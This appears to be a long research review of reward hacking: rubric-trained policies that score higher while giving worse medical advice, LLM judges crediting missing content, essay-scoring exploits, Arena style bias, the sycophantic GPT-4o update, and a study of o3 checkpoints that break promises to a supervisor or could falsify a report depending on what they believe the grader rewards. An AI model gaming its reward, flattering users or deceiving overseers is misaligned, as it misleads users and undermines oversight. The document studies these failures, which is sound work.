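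The team did not repeat the human study, train a policy on the programming task or test the second reward model. Wen and colleagues' result with human evaluators therefore still holds for their setup, in which the reward model could not check the answer. It is weak evidence about ordinary training, where a reward model is usually given everything the question refers to. The programming task had similar but milder faults. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens.

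### More criteria met, worse medical advice

Each criterion in a rubric specifies something the answer has to contain, so a rubric should be harder to satisfy with a confident tone. But a policy can meet many criteria and still give bad advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions for 300 steps. An LLM judge, Doubao-mini, checked each answer against a rubric of typically 20 to 30 criteria, and the reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met.

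They tested the policy on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by clearly telling them that they need emergency care.

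Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell in all three training runs, and an 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the training of the 4-billion-parameter model and tested it at intervals, its appropriateness score dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers on both measures, so no clinician judged them. On a large set of answers that physicians had already judged, its agreement with the physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the average physician's 0.65. It did worse on complex responses, at 0.45 compared with 0.57.

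When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

The incentive was already visible when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers. Naming an item raised the reward substantially, while deleting the key recommendation barely lowered it. Adding a needless high-risk test changed the reward by just 0.3, because the rubric had no criterion against it. A correct decision about urgency can carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce, so maximizing the total reward doesn't favor the harder task.

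### Testing other explanations

The researchers then varied the training to find the cause. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three runs for every trained policy.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
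| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Criteria grouped and rewritten | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Grouped and rewritten, one criterion added | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Length alone cannot explain the loss, although training on the weighted sum increased the average answer length from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about one point. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control alone does not rule out length. But the policy trained on one overall score averaged 10,700 characters per answer and scored almost ten points higher than the policy with the halved limit.

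The choice of judge affected the size of the loss but not its direction. GPT-5.6-luna, from a different model family, generally gave lower scores and rated the trained policy far below the untrained model, 14.4 compared with 33.7. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, recorded a coverage gain of 17.7 points and an appropriateness loss of 8.2. A developer who evaluated the policy with a judge from that family would have seen a large improvement and a modest loss.

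A strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy close to the untrained model. It also eliminated most of the gain in coverage.

It worked better to group the criteria and count a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. With the wording unchanged, grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. The full method raised the score to 36.8, recovering 38% of the loss, but the score was still 17 points below the untrained model's.

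Having the judge read the whole list and then give one score from 1 to 10 did just as well, at 36.7. A version of the grouped rubric with partial credit scored 36.3. The benefit therefore seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, rather than from a strict all-or-nothing rule.

An answer meets the added criterion in the table if it addresses the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. The researchers do not count this criterion as part of their method because it closely matches what the physicians' criteria cover.

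### Other subjects

The collapse was not universal. The researchers also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing, and compared all four subjects on four general criteria: addressing the main request first, adapting to the user, leaving out unhelpful or repeated material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. Two judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing any rubric. The judges' columns in the table show how often each preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts. The last column shows how much naming an item raised the reward before training.

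| Subject | Change in appropriateness | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna | Reward for naming an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% | +7.3 |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% | +2.4 |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% | +1.3 |

Rubric training clearly improved writing. Both judges almost always preferred the trained policy, even without a rubric. The researchers do not know why writing differs from medicine, but they suggest that a writing policy may work new material into the text, while a medical policy adds it at the end.

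In dialogue, appropriateness fell somewhat, but both judges still preferred the trained policy more often than not.

The two judges reached opposite verdicts on the science answers. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges weighed those qualities differently. None of the four criteria covers scientific accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 44.7% for the 4B model and from 42.9% to 49.8% for the 8B model. The test has 198 questions and results varied by several points between runs, but there is no sign that the policy's scientific knowledge got worse as its answers became less focused. On MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.6% for the 4B medical policy and stayed almost level for the 8B one.

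Appropriateness fell most in medicine, where naming an item was rewarded most. But the rubrics differ in other ways too. The science rubrics, for example, average 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 in the other subjects. Four subjects are too few to separate these explanations.

### Undeserved credit and missing criteria

A policy can exploit a judge that applies the rubric badly, or a rubric that leaves out something important. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the judge's part in a simple formula:

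judge's score = true quality + bias + random noise

Training can raise the bias term, for example by making answers longer or more flattering.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check each criterion for which the policy had just begun to receive credit, to see whether it deserved that credit.

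With the weak judge, the share of new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

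The judges' mistakes were split roughly equally among three kinds. The judges gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, credited something the answer merely implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, in nearly the same proportions.

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare the untrained model with the medical policy trained on the stronger judge. The frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 with training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

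The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might be misleading. As training went on, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

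*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this reversal to the weighted sum, while Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to missing criteria. The medical results support both explanations. Compared with the plain weighted sum, adding the criterion about scope raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, grouping and rewriting the criteria raised it by 10.8, and doing both raised it by 17.1.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) directly tests whether judges notice when required content is missing. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

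To measure how often this happens, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only general remarks that did not satisfy the criterion, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore reduced how often the judges gave credit, but by much less than it should have.

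Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these judges. The reward rose while the rubric score from three stronger judges fell. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so expert authorship does not protect a rubric from a judge that gives credit for content missing from the answer.

Developers can watch for this by grading the same answers with a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does so every 20 steps, on prompts unlike those in training, and tracks how much the training judge overrates the policy. To counter this, it leaves out criteria at random during training.

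Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the policy write answers given the rubric, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. If the policy is learning what the rubric requires, the gap between the two shrinks. In all four main training runs, this signal correlated with the frontier judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97. The training judge's score kept rising, so it did not indicate when to stop training.

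### Rewarding legal style

*Better Call Reward* trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based only on the form of the answer. The reward was a weighted sum of citations (1.0), legal terms (0.7) and length (0.3), each measured relative to the untrained model's answers, and it did not depend on the verdict.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
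| Answers with a verdict in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when a verdict was given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Average words | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy collapsed because only about 35 of the 320 answers still included a verdict. That was too few to tell whether the policy's legal reasoning had changed. A bare "Answer: Yes" would have scored about −1.1, while the average score in the second half of training was about 1.0.

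However, the length limit may have cut off many of the verdicts, rather than the policy having learned to avoid commitment. Answers could be no longer than 256 tokens, and the instructions put the verdict at the end. The score kept rewarding length beyond that limit, so the policy filled the space. In either case, the reward did not encourage the policy to leave room for a verdict.

In one check of the citations, the researchers extracted 12 case names. All 12 looked plausible, but five were the same name, *Boxx v. Long*. Because a plausible name does not show that a case exists, the researchers recommend counting only citations that appear in a case-law database.

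This score was hand-built and not based on any legal expert's preferences, but it shows that optimization can produce legal style without any legal answer.

### Rewards for factual accuracy

Rewards meant to measure truth can also reward form. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compares five methods, all with previously reported gains on their own tests, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and the results of checking claims in short biographies against web searches.

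| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Supported claims per biography | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% |

FAITH had the highest share of supported claims because it had learned to reply in a few words. Its training examples were short answers to factual questions, and its reward counted a reply as correct if it appeared anywhere in the correct answer. When asked for a biography, it usually made less than one claim.

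KnowRL's reward is sensible, but it can favor declining to answer. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 1. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, on average, which is more than declining earns only if p is above two-thirds. Before KnowRL training, the Llama model was right on only 18% of the questions it attempted on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. A model with that accuracy would earn more by always declining. The released KnowRL model declines most SimpleQA questions, and its reported score rises partly because the measure excludes the questions it declines.

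After the researchers excluded irrelevant claims, FactGRPO's combined score for precision and detail in biographies rose slightly, by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was the only statistically significant improvement apart from FAITH's brief replies.

The original methods could still work despite these results, because the researchers trained small add-on modules instead of the full models, ran each method once and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training. The untrained model's answers scored higher on FLAME's own reward than those of the policy trained with that reward, so the policy had not successfully exploited it. The web check also made errors in an audit of 300 claims, where it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, counting only claims on which both human annotators agreed.

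### Where expert criteria helped

The best medical result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also came from using a rubric score, but to select answers for training rather than as a reward in reinforcement learning. RubricHub, the dataset that supplied the medical questions, includes example answers, each the highest-scoring of six attempts. Training on these answers raised Qwen3-4B's appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3 and the 8B model's from 62.5 to 75.6. It also raised the 4B model's coverage more than reinforcement learning on the weighted sum did.

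This fits the curve that Gao and colleagues described, since choosing the best of six answers optimizes for a score far less than 300 steps of training does. But the models that wrote the answers may also have been better than Qwen3-4B, so the comparison isn't clean. Imitation also lowered the 8B model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 12 points.

Fan and Yoon got better answers from reinforcement learning by making credit harder to earn. In MetaRubric, the judge scores whether an answer satisfies a criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it. The answer receives the lowest of the three scores, so a generous score on one cannot make up for missing content. The training reward also includes how well a small language model answers factual questions using only the policy's reply. Between stages of training, the method rewords ambiguous criteria and gives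 more weight to the kinds the policy often fails.

The table compares MetaRubric with ordinary rubric training on PubMedQA, which has a known answer of yes, no or maybe to each biomedical question.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary rubric | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 70.0% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 48.0% | 51.6% | 72.0% |

Even the ordinary rubric raised the accuracy of both Qwen models by about 20 points or more. But one criterion in each PubMedQA rubric contained the correct answer, so the rubric worked partly as a verifier. The gains are therefore evidence only for rubrics that include the correct answer.

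HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations graded by GPT-5.5, has no such answer key. Qwen3-4B's accuracy score rose from 8.8 to 10.6 with the ordinary rubric and to 13.0 with MetaRubric. A different training algorithm, Dr. GRPO, reached 13.3, so the choice of algorithm can matter as much as the changes to the rubric.

MetaRubric's improved criteria worked less well when they were kept fixed throughout training. When Fan and Yoon retrained Qwen3-4B from the start on the final rubric, the score reached only 9.0. They suggest that a rubric helps most when it changes along with the policy's mistakes, but they ran each experiment only once.

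## Evidence from systems in use

Computers were scoring writing by its resemblance to approved work decades before anyone trained a chatbot that way. Schools, companies and customers acted on these scores, so students and firms had reasons to raise them. These cases therefore show behavior that laboratory tests miss. Few had a comparison group, however, so they often show that a score went wrong but not why.

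### Essay marking

The first automated essay marker was Project Essay Grade, which the educational psychologist Ellis Page introduced in 1966. Page used "trins", for intrinsic variables, to mean the qualities a teacher cares about, such as fluency, and "proxes", for approximations, to mean things a computer can count, such as words and commas. His program gave each prox the weight that best predicted human judges' marks. A reward model is also fitted to human judgments, but it learns its own features, while Page had to choose his in advance. In both cases, a prox can change without the trin changing, as when a student writes more words but no more fluently.

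The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE test for applicants to graduate schools, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) explained to writing experts how e-rater worked and invited them to write GRE essays that it would score higher or lower than they deserved. The team then compared e-rater's scores with those of two trained readers. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than too low. One of the most successful essays repeated the same few paragraphs dozens of times, much like the repeated questions that did well on ROUGE-L. The team warned that e-rater could fail if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. Later versions flag essays of this kind (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014).

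Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the BABEL Generator, which turns a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, he explains that he wanted to show that students could get high marks from several scoring programs by adding the right proxies to any essay, however incoherent. In 2018 ETS researchers described a filter that detects BABEL essays, but detecting them doesn't change which features raise the score of an essay that a student wrote.

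Defenders of automated marking usually cited its agreement with human markers. In *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, Burstein and Chodorow report average agreement of about 92%, both between two human readers and between readers and e-rater. Studies of essay marking often use a generous standard, counting two scores as agreeing if they are within one point on a six-point scale. If readers gave 25% of essays a 3, 35% a 4 and 20% a 5, a program that gave every essay a 4 would agree with them 80% of the time.

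Agreement also reveals little about the reasons for a mark. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman argues that agreement proved insufficient as a defense, citing two of ETS's own researchers, Attali and Burstein. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (2006), they presented a version with a small set of features chosen to be meaningful, whose weights could come entirely from expert judgment. ETS has also acknowledged that researchers know little about how human markers think, which weakens confidence in programs designed to imitate human marks.

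The attempts to fool e-rater show that an essay could score well without being good, but not how often ordinary candidates managed this or whether students who practiced for e-rater became worse writers. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar students whose essays were marked in different ways.

### AI judges of pupils' writing

The question is open again because language models can respond to meaning as well as to word counts. No More Marking, a British company, uses them to decide which of two pieces of schoolwork is better. One of its trials covered 5,251 pupils aged 11 and 12 in 44 schools, according to Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment*.

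Christodoulou and Wheadon's *The black box of AI assessment* reviewed the company's first year of results in April 2026. It separates reliability (whether repeated marking gives the same result) from validity (whether the result measures what it should). AI judges agree with one another more than human judges do, so they are reliable. But Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that a program that only measured length would be reliable too.

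The main evidence offered for the validity of these systems is that AI judges agree with human judges on 82% to 83% of pairs of creative writing, while two humans agree on about 85%. If all the disagreements were independent random errors, each human would match a shared view on about 92% of pairs and the AI on about 89%. However, the errors may not be independent. If people and AI judges both overvalue long pieces, that shared bias will raise their agreement without making their judgments of quality more accurate.

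The AI's scores also rose with age along the curve that earlier research on children's writing had found, and a pupil's score in one session predicted the score in the next. Word counts would probably show both patterns, since older children write more and a child who writes a lot once is likely to do so again. In one comparison, the company divided schools between AI and human judges, and the correlations between sessions were similar. This is the closest the evidence comes to a control group, but it compares only the consistency of the marks, not the quality of the teaching that follows from them.

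Christodoulou and Wheadon run the company that sells the system. Christodoulou reports that most of the large disagreements come from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting, and that she has found no way to trick the AI judges. The company has not yet tested this with deliberate attacks or measured "washback", the change in teaching and learning once pupils know that an AI will judge their work. E-rater's weaknesses showed under these conditions. Humans still make 10% of the judgments, enough for two people to see every piece.

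Results from one kind of writing may not apply to other schoolwork. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with human markers on structured questions, essays and scientific plots. They tested the models without a solution, with a correct one and with a false one, and found that the validity of the models' marking depended strongly on the task. They also assessed the accuracy of the marks separately from the ranking of students. For example, a judge that takes ten marks off every script ranks the students perfectly but could fail many who should pass.

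Ofqual, England's exam regulator, states in *Principles of AI use in marking* that using AI alone to decide a student's mark breaks its rules.

### Style on the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, turns its visitors' votes into a public ranking. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models, except that each chatbot has a single strength, β, instead of a separate score for every answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's researchers added style to the formula:

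P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ · z )

Here z lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The weights γ are estimated from the votes along with the strengths. For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which is then normalized. Dividing by the total makes the measure proportional. A 20-token answer against a 40-token one gives −0.33, while 500 tokens against 520 gives only −0.02.

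The weight on length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS normalized each difference by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes between two equally strong chatbots. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers containing them.

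The table shows how five chatbots' ranks changed when the formula accounted for each kind of style. Several chatbots can share a rank.

| Chatbot | Original rank | Length | Formatting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

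When LMSYS adjusted its chatbot rankings for style, half of the 20 chatbots it listed moved by three places or more. But the leader stayed first, so voters were not rewarding style alone.

LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. If working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more accurate, the formula attributes some of the effect of accuracy to length, and the correction removes that part. The formula may also leave out some features of style. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and emotional tone, with the same caveat. Laboratory tests of format bias avoid confusing style with accuracy by changing only the style of an answer, and LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of its own.

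### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison quoted, Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place. Meta had released a different version to the public. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, testers noticed that the leaderboard labeled the entry as optimized for conversation.

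In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena responded that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Controlling for style lowered it from second place to fifth. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

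Comparing two versions of the same model is better than most comparisons in this record, but still rough. The measured style accounts for only three of the 30 places between them. The rest could reflect emoticons and tone, which the correction did not cover at the time, or real differences in content. Outsiders cannot tell without a list of what Meta changed. The number of places also exaggerates the gap in scores, because neighboring models often scored nearly the same.

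Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed early reports of uneven quality on unfinished implementations. But in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

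A company can also raise its leaderboard score by testing many versions of a model and choosing the one that scores highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one provider tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above their true level. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that larger laboratories submit more because they develop more.

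### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

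A modest change in reward weights can make training start to favor flattery. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 3 on user feedback. If feedback makes up 20% of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.2 points. At 30%, flattery raises it by 0.2.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests of behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

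The A/B test had a comparison group, but it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. These measures are similar to the signal that OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on both. The test could show that people liked the update, but not that it was good for them.

The evidence about causes is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. To separate the effects of these changes, OpenAI would have to train versions that each left one out, and its account reports no such experiment. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when quantitative results were good.

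### Models that act on what the grader rewards

A policy can also learn about the scoring process itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A belief here is information the model absorbed in training and acts on. The grader can be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor.

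Ordinary scores cannot reveal reward-seeking, because a model that follows its developer's wishes and one that follows the grader behave identically whenever the two agree. The researchers therefore made them disagree. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, including news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and the developer another. For example, the grader might prefer single quotation marks in computer code and the developer double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is:

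grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the developer prefers them

A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of about zero, and one that follows the developer has a negative gap. The reversal matters because a model trained only on documents about the grader's preference may infer that users share it. The researchers put the preferences in training documents instead of the prompt because a capable model might recognize such a prompt as a test.

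They applied the method to four saved versions (checkpoints) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Customers used a different version of o3. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew during the run, whether the opposing party was the developer, users or a fictional European law. The growth was clear on some tests, but results were mixed on others. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

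A second experiment made honesty conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

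In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it received any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A test in which the model could falsify a regulatory report showed a similar pattern.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On the other three coding tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The measure also rose in two models that Redwood Research, a separate group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average gap on a question of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points.

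Each measurement has its own control, the copy trained on reversed documents, so the study gives good evidence that these checkpoints responded to beliefs about the grader. The claim that training increased the response is based on a single run, and another run could turn out differently. The researchers examined other explanations for the increase, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for it.

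Reward-seeking differs from copying surface features. A policy that learned to use Markdown because Markdown scored well would probably keep using it after learning that its grader now scores plain text higher, whereas a reward-seeking policy would switch. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar distinction between reward-seeking and reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult tests can hack its reward without representing the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behavior.

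The two problems would also respond differently to a better reward model. Training against one that no longer favors long answers should weaken a habit of padding. A reward-seeking policy would switch to whatever the new reward model favors, which might be correctness, but it would have a reason to be correct only where it expected the reward model to check.
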